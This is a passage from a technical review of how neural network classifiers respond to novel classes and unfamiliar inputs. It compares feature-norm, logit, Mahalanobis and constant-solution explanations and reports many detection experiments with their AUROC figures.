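Distance in feature space can also detect held-out classes better than softmax confidence in small networks. In *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*, Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026) trained a network to recognize the odours of plant diseases from 14 gas-sensor channels. For odours held out of training, distance reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.57 for softmax confidence. The result may not carry over to other sensors, since a combination of classifiers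 had a higher average than distance on a second dataset. That difference was not statistically significant.

The second prediction was that hiding part of a known object would make it look novel. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with the blurred PASCAL images. With sharp images of both known and novel objects, the largest logit had an AUROC of 0.671. When they blurred the known objects and left the novel ones sharp, the AUROC fell to 0.540, close to chance. The hypothesis predicts this drop, but a blurred patch inside a sharp photograph is itself unusual, so a detector that responded to unusual content could fail in the same way.

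The third prediction was that training on additional classes would improve novelty detection, because the network would learn more informative features. Dietterich and Guyer chose 10 classes of CIFAR-100 as known and another 10 as novel. They trained one network on only the 10 known classes and another on those plus the remaining 80, each with its own label. For both networks, the novelty score was the largest logit among the 10 known classes. The additional classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

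Unlike the training on known unknowns in the previous section, which taught the network to reject the extra images, this training taught it to recognize them, and its features became more specialized. The threshold was set so that 40% of all activations on known images exceeded it. At that threshold, most features of the smaller classifier were active on 30% to 50% of those images. Training on additional classes widened this range, and five of the 384 features were active on at most 2% of the images.

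The second network also trained on nine times as many classes, and therefore on much more data, which may have improved its features in other ways. Novel images still activated fewer features than known ones after this training. The AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance hardly improved, reaching 0.588.

### Weak or diffuse

A weak response is small overall, while a diffuse response is spread across many features with none standing out. If a known image has the feature vector (4, 1, 0, 0), a weak response might be (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) and a diffuse one might be (2, 2, 2, 2), which is about as long as the known vector. The known image has one feature above a threshold of 1, the weak response has none, and the diffuse response has four.

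The drop from 10 active features to 6 fits the weak pattern, as do the shorter feature vectors that Vaze and colleagues measured. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) gives similar evidence from a two-feature network trained on CIFAR-10. Photographs of house numbers clustered near the origin, where both features are small, rather than along the boundaries between classes.

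"Weak" therefore describes these networks' responses more exactly than "diffuse", though novel CIFAR-10 images still had more than half as many active features as known ones. "Diffuse" better describes the output when the features become very small, because the probabilities then approach a constant prediction, which the next section discusses.

### What a familiarity detector misses

If a detector depends on familiar features, anything that adds or removes them can mislead it. Dietterich and Guyer point out that a novel object can go unnoticed beside a familiar one. In a photograph of a dog next to an unknown machine, the dog activates the usual features and keeps the logit for the dog class high. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately.

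They also expect adversarial attacks, small changes to an image designed to mislead a network, to defeat the score easily. An attacker needs to raise only one logit to hide a novel object, and could make a known object look novel by lowering the logits of enough classes.

Dietterich and Guyer suspect that the limitation is inherent in learning features from data that lack the novel classes. They compare it to a 1970 experiment in which Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens among only vertical or only horizontal lines. The kittens became virtually blind to lines at right angles to those they had grown up with.

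One possible solution is a general detector for interesting parts of an image. If it marked a region that activated few learned features, the region might contain something new. Dietterich and Guyer expect less from methods that only estimate a classifier's uncertainty more carefully, because those methods would still use the same features.

### Larger and newer networks

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found that scores sensitive to the feature norm, such as the largest logit, were the most reliable overall. But for a ResNet-50 tested on novel classes of birds and ImageNet objects, the largest logit was barely better than the top probability, with an average AUROC of 0.8074 compared with 0.8068. Its advantage came from detecting known classes with a changed appearance, such as drawings or noisy photographs, where it scored 0.779 compared with 0.755 for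 the top probability. A weaker response is therefore not specific to new classes, and a detector based on it may also reject known objects that the network should recognize.

Novel inputs do not always produce shorter feature vectors either. Müller and Hein attribute the earlier findings mostly to simple networks trained for a very long time. PostMax, one of the scores that did well in the previous section, is based on the opposite observation, that unknown inputs have longer vectors.

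Rabinowitz and colleagues compared these scores on five ImageNet networks and four novel datasets. They used the area measure from the previous section's ImageNet tests, which combines classification with rejection of unknowns. The largest logit scored below PostMax in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset, and below even the top probability in all 20.

The choice of measure explains some of this. AUROC falls when a score gives a low value to a misclassified image from a known class, while the combined measure does not depend on the values given to such images. On TinyImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs, Vaze and colleagues found that switching from the top probability to the largest logit raised AUROC from 0.689 to 0.696 but lowered the combined measure from 0.514 to 0.507.

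PostMax divides the largest logit by the feature norm, so apart from any bias term, its score depends on the direction of the features, not their strength. Müller and Hein's rescaling likewise makes the Mahalanobis distance depend on direction rather than strength. PostMax's success indicates that direction is the better guide to novelty for many large networks.

The familiarity hypothesis is consistent with this, because an image may lack the features of every known class and still activate other features strongly. But those other features could be informative, and the largest logit depends little on them. Under Rabinowitz and colleagues' attenuation hypothesis, each class has small weights on many features that matter for other classes, so an unexpected response in those features hardly changes its logit.

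One ImageNet class in Hiera-H, a large image network, illustrates this. The average logit was 8.96 for 40 known images and 8.14 for the novel images that the network most confidently put in the same class. The paper's own score, COSTARR, compares an image's features and their weighted contributions with the averages for the predicted class, then multiplies the result by a rescaled logit. It separated the two groups more clearly, at 0.647 for the known images and 0.369 for the novel ones.

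Tests of COSTARR's components give only modest support for the idea that the discarded information matters. On NINCO, a set of novel images chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet-1K, Hiera-H scored 0.706 on the combined measure with the largest logit and 0.812 with COSTARR. Using only the raw features gave 0.809, and using only the weighted contributions gave 0.807. Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing an image with the typical pattern of its predicted class, and the pattern after weighting was nearly as useful as the one before.

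*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) builds on Vaze and colleagues' conclusion that good features matter most. It shapes the features with training methods that scale vectors to length 1 and compare only their directions. To these methods it adds a rule that pulls an image more strongly towards its own class when the image is close to a competing class. This addition improved AUROC on the Semantic Shift Benchmark by up to 4.7%.

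Van den Bergh and colleagues found that scores that take account of the feature norm generally helped, but that they worsened magnitude collapse in models trained with the losses that cause it.

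## Predictions that fall back to the training average

Many held-out objects produced a weak response in the classifiers of the previous section, but a network still gives some output when its response is weak. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards one fixed prediction. This is roughly the best guess possible without seeing the input.

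### The optimal constant solution

Kang and colleagues call this guess the optimal constant solution. It is the single output f with the lowest average loss L over the N training labels y₁ to y_N:

f* = the f that minimizes (1/N) · (L(f, y₁) + … + L(f, y_N))

The constant solution f* depends on the loss. For an ordinary classifier, it gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. If half the training images are cats, 30% are dogs and 20% are birds, f* is 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for bird. For a network trained with squared error to predict a number, f* is the average training label. For a network that predicts both a number and its uncertainty, f* is the average and spread of all the training labels.

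When Kang and colleagues rotated digits or added noise to photographs, networks that predict their own uncertainty gave larger values for it, as expected if their outputs drift towards the constant solution. This helps to rule out the simpler explanation that strange inputs merely make all of a network's outputs smaller, which would also even out a classifier's probabilities.

### Measuring the drift

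Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets. The test inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches of ImageNet objects, clip art of household items, skin images from other countries, blurred faces and product reviews by new users. They used mostly convolutional image networks, and used DistilBERT, a small language model, for the reviews.

The OOD score measures how unusual a test set is compared with the training data. A simple second classifier is trained to distinguish the two sets, and the score is the average probability that it gives to the right answer on the test set. The score is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly.

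For networks that output probabilities, they measured the distance to the constant solution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the network gives the K classes probabilities p₁ to p_K and the constant solution gives them q₁ to q_K, the distance is:

D = p₁ · log(p₁/q₁) + … + p_K · log(p_K/q_K)

With ten equally common classes, D is 2.30 minus the entropy of the output, so it is 2.30 for a completely certain prediction and 0 when all ten classes get equal probability. For networks trained on squared error, the distance was the mean squared difference from the constant solution.

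The distance fell as the OOD score rose, fairly consistently across losses, architectures and kinds of data. But the OOD score measures how easily one can distinguish two datasets, which is not always how hard the new one is. A test set of only white cats would score high even if the training data contained many white cats. Kang and colleagues also kept only the product reviews that the network misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice favours the hypothesis.

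### How the signal shrinks

The proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. Training fits the weights of each layer to a few directions in which the activations for training data mostly lie.
2. A strange input produces activations that lie partly outside these directions. The weights barely respond to that part, so a smaller signal reaches the next layer.
3. The same loss occurs in later layers, and the signal keeps shrinking.
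4. Each layer also adds biases, which are the same for every input. Once little signal is left, the biases largely determine the output, and in trained networks their combined effect is close to the constant solution.

Suppose classes A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the training data, and the biases alone would produce these probabilities. A familiar image of C might add 6 to the logit for C, which raises its probability to 0.99. If only a twentieth of that increase remains, the probabilities are 0.47, 0.28 and 0.25, close to the training shares. If a third remains, C still gets 0.65, so moderate shrinkage can leave the output far from the training shares.

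Kang and colleagues checked these steps in a four-layer digit network and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. With more rotation or noise, less of the activation lay along the main directions of the weights, and the signal in the later layers became smaller. The output they calculated for a signal of zero at a late layer closely matched the constant solution. The signal also shrank in an ImageNet network shown sketches, and in smaller networks with and without normalization layers. This shrinkage is consistent with the lower counts of active features for held-out classes in the previous section.

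Two of the paper's own tests showed the opposite pattern. Digits altered by an adversarial attack produced larger activations than ordinary digits, and outputs further from the constant solution. Adding impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) to photographs had the same effect on a network that estimates age. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A strange input can therefore strengthen the signal if it happens to contain a feature the network uses.

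Müller and Hein found that black or single-colour images often produced shorter feature vectors in the ImageNet networks of the previous section, even though novel images did not reliably do so.

### What the theory assumes

Kang and colleagues also proved a version of the mechanism for a simplified network that sorts inputs of limited size into two classes. The network has no biases, and its units are ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Training proceeds in infinitely small steps and ends with every training example on the correct side of the decision boundary by some margin.

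Under these conditions, and with enough data and limited weights, the average size of the activations for known inputs stays above a minimum in every layer. If the network is also deeper and wider than the task requires, each layer's weights respond almost entirely to a single direction. If a new input has little activation along that direction in even one layer, the final output is small, up to a remainder that depends on the depth.

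Kang and colleagues expect new inputs to miss this direction because training never adjusts the network to them. Their measurements support this expectation, but the theorem does not prove it.

A further result covers a model with one bias added at the output and two classes labelled +1 and −1. The bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. If 70 of these examples are positive and 30 are negative, the bias is positive. The bias approximates the constant solution only if the mix of labels near the boundary resembles the mix in the whole training set.

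Results for extremely unusual inputs may also be a poor guide to moderately unusual ones. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) proved that a detector of harmful shift works on sufficiently unusual data tables, where they expect a network's predictions to be uncertain. The theorem's condition held on none of the ten benchmarks where they estimated it, although the effect behind the detector was in the predicted direction on nine.

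### Making abstention the default

If a network falls back to a known prediction, its designers can try to make that prediction a safe one. In Kang and colleagues' example, a system earns +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally likely classes, a blind guess is worth:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

In one experiment, a network was trained to predict the reward of each option, and the option with the highest prediction was chosen. The constant solution for this network is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that falls back to it abstains. This result depends on the rewards. If the reward for a wrong answer were only −0.1, a blind guess would have an expected reward of +0.01, and the network would fall back to guessing.

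In tests on CIFAR-10, household objects and two sets of animals and objects, the reward network and an ordinary classifier earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became stranger, the reward network abstained more often and its advantage over the classifier grew. Its results were also fairly close to those of an ideal system that was given the rewards and whose confidence had been corrected using the strange images.

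The ordinary classifier was a weak baseline because it was trained without the option to abstain. If the probability of being right is p, answering has an expected reward of 5p − 4, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. A classifier that abstained whenever its top probability was below 0.8 would have been a stronger baseline. Kang and colleagues say that their method is probably not the best available and that they used it to show how the choice of loss affects behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

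A follow-up on language models suggests that the fallback need not be the average of all the training data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B further on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions approached half B and half C.

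The model had apparently learned a separate guess for questions it could not answer. When the unfamiliar training questions had "I don't know" as their answer, the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When just as many training questions had that answer but they were not limited to unfamiliar ones, the model's replies did not depend on familiarity.

### Unseen subtypes and novel classes

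Kang and colleagues' analysis assumes covariate shift: a rotated 6, for example, is still a 6. Their evidence on novel classes is therefore indirect.

The closest tests use BREEDS, a benchmark whose training and test images share the same classes but show different subtypes, for example different breeds within the class "dog". The outputs again moved towards the constant solution, and the reward network abstained more often. These results come from ordinary photographs in which the object itself is new, rather than the style or image quality. But a new breed shares many features with familiar ones and should still be classified as a dog, so these tests don't cover an animal that belongs to none of the classes.

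The Devanagari characters shown to a digit network in an earlier section are a more direct test. The network's outputs for them had an average entropy of 0.318, which is about 1.98 away from that of ten equal probabilities, compared with 2.29 for digits. So the outputs had moved only about 13% of the way to the constant solution.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, report similar figures for other novel classes. The top probability of their digit network averaged 0.991 on digits, 0.821 on letters, 0.654 on clothing and 0.492 on grayscale photographs. For a CIFAR-10 network, it averaged 0.949 on known classes, 0.764 on the objects in CIFAR-100 and 0.825 on noise. Predicting the training average would give about 0.10 in all these cases. Predictions therefore drift toward the average on novel classes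 too, but they often stop far short of it, and stranger inputs do not always produce more drift.

In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) trained networks on groups of classes in sequence and measured the features of classes the networks had not yet been trained on. The average feature vector of each such class had almost no component in the directions that separate the known classes.

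They also proved that the part of this average outside those directions shrinks to zero late in training if the training uses weight decay, which slightly reduces all weights at every step. The proof assumes that the component is near zero, as they measured. The shrinkage can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, used in one of their CIFAR-100 setups, the average takes about 69,000 steps to halve.

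The features of a novel class can average near zero even when individual images get strong responses. If half the images resemble one known class and half resemble another, their features can partly cancel out in the average, while the network is confident about each image. The theorem allows for this because the spread of the features need not vanish along with their average.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes a network's prediction in terms of corrections from training examples. Inputs unlike the training data received weak or ambiguous corrections. The digits 5 to 9, which were absent from training, stayed mixed together while the known digits separated.

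### Growing confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that multiplying almost any input to a ReLU classifier by a large enough number brings the top probability arbitrarily close to 1. This seems to contradict the drift towards a constant.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input x:

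f(x) = Vx + a

As α grows, the scaled input αx eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on the logits are α · Vx + a, so the gaps between them grow linearly with α. With two classes, a gap of 0.3α gives the leading class a probability of 0.95 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 30. This requires only that no two classes have identical rows in V, because their logits would then grow at the same rate.

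Both findings can be true because they concern different changes to the input. Magnifying an input strengthens the signal while the biases stay the same. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the signal weakens and the biases dominate the output. Pearce and colleagues make the same distinction between magnified inputs and unfamiliar images whose pixels stay within the normal range. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are limited.

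Networks can still be highly confident when pixel values stay within the normal range. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for the digit network and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network. They then cut the values back to the normal range, and each of four ordinary networks was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. At a factor of 8.1, this sets about seven in eight colour values to full brightness, so the images are mostly white. They are valid images unlike anything in the training data, but the network's predictions on them do not fall back to the training average.

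Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, also conclude that each finding is correct in its own setting. They expect outputs to diverge in networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalization layers. To test this, they trained small networks on x² for x between −3 and 3. At x = 200, where the correct answer is 40,000, a network with GELU units (a smooth relative of ReLU) returned about 1,100. Its output kept growing as x moved further from the training range in either direction.

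A network with sigmoid units, which have bounded outputs, levelled off near 20 on one side of the training range and near 23 on the other. The average of x² over that range is 3, so an output can level off at a constant other than the training average. Rocha and colleagues add that a plausible constant may be more dangerous than a diverging output, because people are less likely to suspect it.

Changes to the architecture can prevent the divergence. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) shows that a single layer normalization, which rescales the activations to a standard size, keeps predictions from growing without limit outside the training range. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves a similar result for ReLU classifiers with a specially designed extra class. As an input moves far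 from the training data, the probability of the extra class overtakes those of the original classes.

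## A dog shown to a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks

A novel object can have all the features that a network uses to recognize a known class. The signal inside the network then stays strong, and the prediction does not drift towards the training average. For example, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with an accuracy of 0.95, and then showed it dogs.

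In a plot of the two directions in which the features varied most, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest known class, separated dogs from images of the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Together, the plot and the low AUROC make it likely that the network represents most dogs much as it represents cats. Neither result alone proves assimilation. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so a plot of two directions can hide differences in the others. The Mahalanobis distance can fail even when the features contain a useful signal, as it did in Dietterich and Guyer's tests.

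### Why training does not separate cats from dogs

The classification loss depends on the features only through the probabilities of the three known classes. To lower this loss, the network needs features that separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, and a feature for fur might be enough. A feature for snout shape could separate cats from dogs, but it does little to help tell a cat from a truck once the network has detected fur.

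The same point can be put in terms of probability. Let u be the features that the network already has, v the snout feature and y the label. Suppose that v carries no further information about the labels of the training images:

P(y | u, v) = P(y | u)

Adding v then cannot improve the best possible predictions on the training classes. If a dog has the same u as a cat, the network gives both the same answer.

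The network might still learn v, a feature that separates dogs from cats, by chance or because it helps classify a few difficult pictures of cats. But the loss never rewards the network for separating the two, so designers cannot count on it learning v.

A network can confidently assign a new object to a known class even when the two look different to a person. Li and colleagues also trained LeNet-5, a small image network, to distinguish cars from trucks. It confidently labelled dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks. The dogs apparently shared whatever the network used to tell trucks from cars. This result concerns only the network's output, so its features for dogs may still have differed from its features for trucks.

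### An oracle for the last layer

Li and colleagues studied how often missing features cause detection to fail in larger networks, using two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. All four had learned the classes of ImageNet-1K. The novel images came from iNaturalist, from a collection of surface patterns called Textures, and from ImageNet-OOD, whose classes come from the larger ImageNet collection and do not overlap in meaning with the known ones.

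For each combination, they trained a linear classifier to separate the feature vectors of known images from those of novel images, and tested it on held-out images. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from examples of the novel classes, which a real detector doesn't have. If even the oracle cannot separate two images, they count their features as indistinguishable.

A second kind of error arises because the Mahalanobis distance uses every feature, including many unrelated to the difference between the known and novel images. Li and colleagues therefore found the directions in which the known and novel features together varied most. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best result, and recomputed the distance. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average.

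Let A be the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, A_s its AUROC with the selected directions and A_o that of the oracle. The total error is then:

1 − A = (1 − A_o) + (A_s − A) + (A_o − A_s)

The first term is the error from indistinguishable features, the second is the error from irrelevant features, and the third is the remaining error. With invented values of 0.75 for A, 0.87 for A_s and 0.92 for A_o, the total error of 0.25 divides into 0.08, 0.12 and 0.05.

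In the two ViTs, selecting the right directions closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. The features contained the information, but the distance gave too much weight to other things.

Which directions help depends on the novel images, however. In one of the ViTs, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD images but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist images. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, two methods designed to discount irrelevant features using only known images, gave little or no improvement in the ViTs.

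### Uncertain labels and novel classes

Scores computed from the logits cannot recover information that the features lack. They also measure how sure the network is about which known label to choose, rather than how novel the image is. The network can be unsure about an image from a class it was trained on and confident about one from a new class.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes. A picture of a desk might contain a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, so it is reasonable for a network to divide its probability among those classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images. The networks were much less certain about these images than about other images from known classes, and the logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

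The opposite error occurred with striped surfaces from the Textures dataset. Every score performed close to chance on them, and a ResNet-50 was highly confident about many of them. ImageNet-1K includes zebras and tigers, so stripes may be strong evidence for a known class even in a picture with no animal.

Li and colleagues also set a threshold that accepted 95% of known images and counted how many novel images passed it. On average across 14 networks and the three novel datasets, 66.5% of novel images passed when the score was the top probability. More than 60% passed with each of the largest logit and two similar scores, entropy and energy.

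The threshold depends on the 5% of known images with the lowest scores, some of which are the crowded photographs that are hard to label. A novel image can pass just because these known images score even lower, so these figures do not mean that the networks assimilated 60% of the novel images.

The same test on a language model is harder to interpret. BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepted about 95% of the sentence pairs in the SNLI dataset. But SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data and differs mainly in its source, image captions, so accepting these pairs is arguably correct.

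### Attempts to repair the detector

Li and colleagues argue that the common remedies, the simplest of which is combining scores, leave the underlying problem in place. They put the Mahalanobis score and the top probability on the same scale and added them. The sum improved detection for some networks on Textures, but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If a dog's features match those of a cat, neither score identifies the dog as belonging to a new class.

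Outlier exposure changes the training instead. Like the entropic loss for the digit network, it trains the network to give every known class the same probability on outliers, which are images from an outside collection. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way, with small ImageNet photographs as the outliers.

Detection improved on most of the novel datasets, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. But the network's accuracy fell by more than 10% on known classes with a changed appearance, such as blurred images or images from another collection. Training a network to be uncertain about a wide range of unfamiliar images can also make it uncertain about an unfamiliar picture of a car.

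Another approach trains several networks, or estimates a range of plausible weights for one, and looks for disagreement. The total uncertainty of the averaged prediction has two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of each network + disagreement between networks

If five networks all give a dog a probability of 0.97 for "cat", their disagreement is zero. Li and colleagues add that disagreement shrinks as the training data grow, even though novel classes do not become rarer. They tested this with a model that estimated a range of weights for the output layer only, and more training data made it worse at detecting novel classes. Since the features were fixed, the test does not cover ensembles whose members learn different features.

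The most direct fix is to add a class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The digit classifiers in an earlier section had the same weakness.

A variation on this idea gives the outside images their own labels. *Deep Transfer Learning for Multiple Class Novelty Detection* (Perera and Patel, 2019) compared this with ordinary training on four datasets. The AUROC rose from 0.827 to 0.848 for everyday objects and from 0.766 to 0.780 for dog breeds, but fell from 0.931 to 0.921 for birds and from 0.841 to 0.754 for Chinese typefaces.

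### Larger models and models of the data

Larger networks trained on more data learn more of the missing features. With a threshold on top class probability that accepts 95% of known images, a ResNet-18 also accepted 83.2% of ImageNet-OOD images. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on unlabelled internet-scale data, accepted 56.2%.

The oracle improved only slowly with scale. Li and colleagues found that indistinguishable features still caused more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD for that DINOv2 model. They call this error irreducible because no detector using those features could remove it. The best of six ordinary detectors performed worse than the oracle for every model they tested.

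An oracle AUROC near 0.95 also means that the features contain enough information for a linear classifier, given the right examples, to order about 95% of pairs of known and novel images correctly. Full assimilation therefore accounts for only a small part of the failures in the strongest models, and much of the rest comes from failing to find the relevant features.

Generative models avoid the limits of class labels because they learn the distribution of the known images. Li and colleagues object that this is not enough to detect novelty, because the probability that an input x is novel depends on the ratio p(x | novel) / p(x), and a model of the known data provides only the denominator.

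In the simplest example, each input is a single number. Known inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel ones from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of the known inputs is the same at −2 and at 2, so a detector that uses it treats the two as equally novel. Yet −2 is about 400 times as likely under the known distribution as under the novel one. This detector has an AUROC of 0.86, while treating larger numbers as more novel gives 0.92, the best possible. A density centred far below zero would produce that better ranking, even though it describes the known inputs very badly.

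Li and colleagues found something similar with real features. They fitted a density model to the features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the density model's covariance matrix with a trivial one. The model described the known images less and less well, but its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. A diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct images from noisy versions, did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, because it could often reconstruct those patterns accurately without having trained on them.

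A density model also needs the right level of detail. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common in the training data, but there are 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat. Each dog breed is then a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of breeds would rate a familiar dog as far more novel than a familiar cat.

### The familiarity trap

Dogs and cats might overlap more than most pairs of classes. In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) measured how detection of novel classes changes with their distance from the known classes. They call a network's tendency to mistake a very similar novel class for a known one, with high confidence, the "familiarity trap".

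One ResNet-50 was trained on 745 species of bird and another on 1,501 species of insect, using photographs from iNaturalist. Both started from random weights, so neither could have learned the novel species during earlier training. Distance is the number of steps up the biological family tree from a novel species to the first group it shares with a species in the network's training set. At one step, the two species share a genus. At four, the novel species is still a bird (or an insect, for the insect network), but from an order absent from training. At seven, it is a plant or a fungus.

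When the largest logit was used as the score, the AUROC for detecting novel species one step away was 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. Detection generally improved with distance but worsened from six steps to seven. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants are partly familiar to the network because they appear in the background of many bird and insect photographs.

Novelty may be only part of the reason for the low figures at one step. The bird network classified only 67.4% of known birds correctly, so it also confused some known species with each other.

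These experiments also support the explanation of why the dog overlaps with the cats. When Lang and colleagues trained networks on coarser labels, such as each bird's genus or family, the networks became worse at detecting novel birds, even those from unfamiliar families or orders. Species labels require a network to learn finer differences, which evidently also help it detect novel birds.

Disagreement between networks did not solve this problem. Lang and colleagues trained ensembles of five complete networks, so the features could differ between members. At one step, disagreement reached an AUROC of 0.670 for birds, compared with 0.701 for the largest logit averaged over the same networks. Disagreement did better than the largest logit only for the most distant novel inputs.

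Lang and colleagues then tried to discourage the shared features directly, by rewarding the network for identifying the species but penalizing features that reveal its genus, family or order. This training moved novel species away from their closest known relatives in feature space. The AUROC at one step rose from 0.680 to 0.699 for birds and from 0.753 to 0.766 for insects, but detection of more distant novelty worsened.

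The cause of the improvement is uncertain, because the opposite treatment helped almost as much. Networks trained to predict genus, family and order as well as species reached 0.693 for birds and 0.766 for insects.

Closely related classes are still difficult for recent methods. On the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the best AUROCs that Bahavan and colleagues reported in 2026 were 0.832 for the easy set of novel birds and 0.726 for the hard set. For aircraft, they were 0.870 and 0.780, and for cars 0.910 and 0.816.

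### What earlier layers contain

The oracle's error is a limit on linear classifiers that use the last layer. A nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. The network computes each layer from the one before, starting with the image, which contains everything needed to tell a dog from a cat. Earlier layers may also contain differences that later layers discard.

Evidence that earlier layers help is mixed. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that intermediate layers generally held more useful information than the last one across six datasets, but it measured accuracy on changed inputs, not detection of novel classes. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) addresses detection and finds that particular hidden layers can do better than the final layer.

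*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) is less encouraging about single earlier layers, which at best gave small and inconsistent gains over the final layer. Combining several layers did steadily reduce the number of novel images that versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, accepted as familiar. A designer using a single earlier layer therefore has to know which one to choose, much as one using the last layer has to know which features matter.

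*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) shows that a network's internal representation can contain information about a novel class that is hard to detect without examples of that class. The tests measure how the representation changes when parts of the network are switched off. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on examples of the novel class used these changes to distinguish it from the known classes, with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector without such examples matched it. When a discussion group about Mac hardware was held out of a text classifier's training, the linear classifier reached 0.882 and the other detectors only 0.51 to 0.60.

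Balachandran also found that a low AUROC can come from a faulty test. One detector scored 0.326 on office memos, well below chance, because memos had been among the training classes and the detector correctly treated them as familiar. When he retrained the network without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911. An audit of 24 standard pairs of known and novel datasets found no sign of this mistake in 23. The exception, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the novel set, appears to be a difficult pair rather than a faulty test.

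### Broader training

Li and colleagues recommend training on many classes, which also helped in Dietterich and Guyer's CIFAR-100 test. Among 54 ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones were generally better at detecting novel classes. Above about 75% accuracy, the training data mattered more. Some networks improved sharply on ImageNet-OOD after training on ImageNet-21K, but the ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21K, so their classes were no longer new to those networks.

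Perera and Patel had earlier shown how broader training can break up an overlap in the features that two classes activate. They trained a network on 128 classes of everyday objects, including calculators, then showed it images of playing cards. The cards activated many of the same features as a calculator and received a high calculator score.

As a remedy, Perera and Patel trained the same features on a second, unrelated set of labelled images, with a separate output layer for each set. Some features then respond to objects outside the known classes and count as evidence against all of those classes. They call these "globally negative filters". They also added a loss that pushes the correct class's score up and all others down. After this training, the playing cards also activated features that calculators did not, and their calculator score dropped sharply.

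The full method raised the AUROC from 0.827 to 0.869 for everyday objects and from 0.766 to 0.825 for dog breeds. The result for dogs is less convincing because the network was pretrained on ImageNet, the source of the dog photographs. In a separate test on everyday objects, the AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.864 with the second set of images alone, to 0.865 with the new loss alone, and to 0.906 with both.

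### CORE: using what the predicted class leaves out

Broader training changes the network, but a detector might also make better use of the features that a finished network already has. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, split the feature vector z into two parts. If w is the weight vector of the predicted class, the parts are:

z∥ = (z · w / ‖w‖²) · w

z⊥ = z − z∥

The first part lies along w and determines the logit of the predicted class. The second, the residual, does not affect that logit. Yang, Kim and Bahk found that residuals of known images from the same class tend to point in a similar direction. CORE averages this direction for each class and measures the cosine of the angle between the average and a new image's residual. It then puts this cosine on the same scale as the energy score, which summarizes the size of all the logits, and adds the two.

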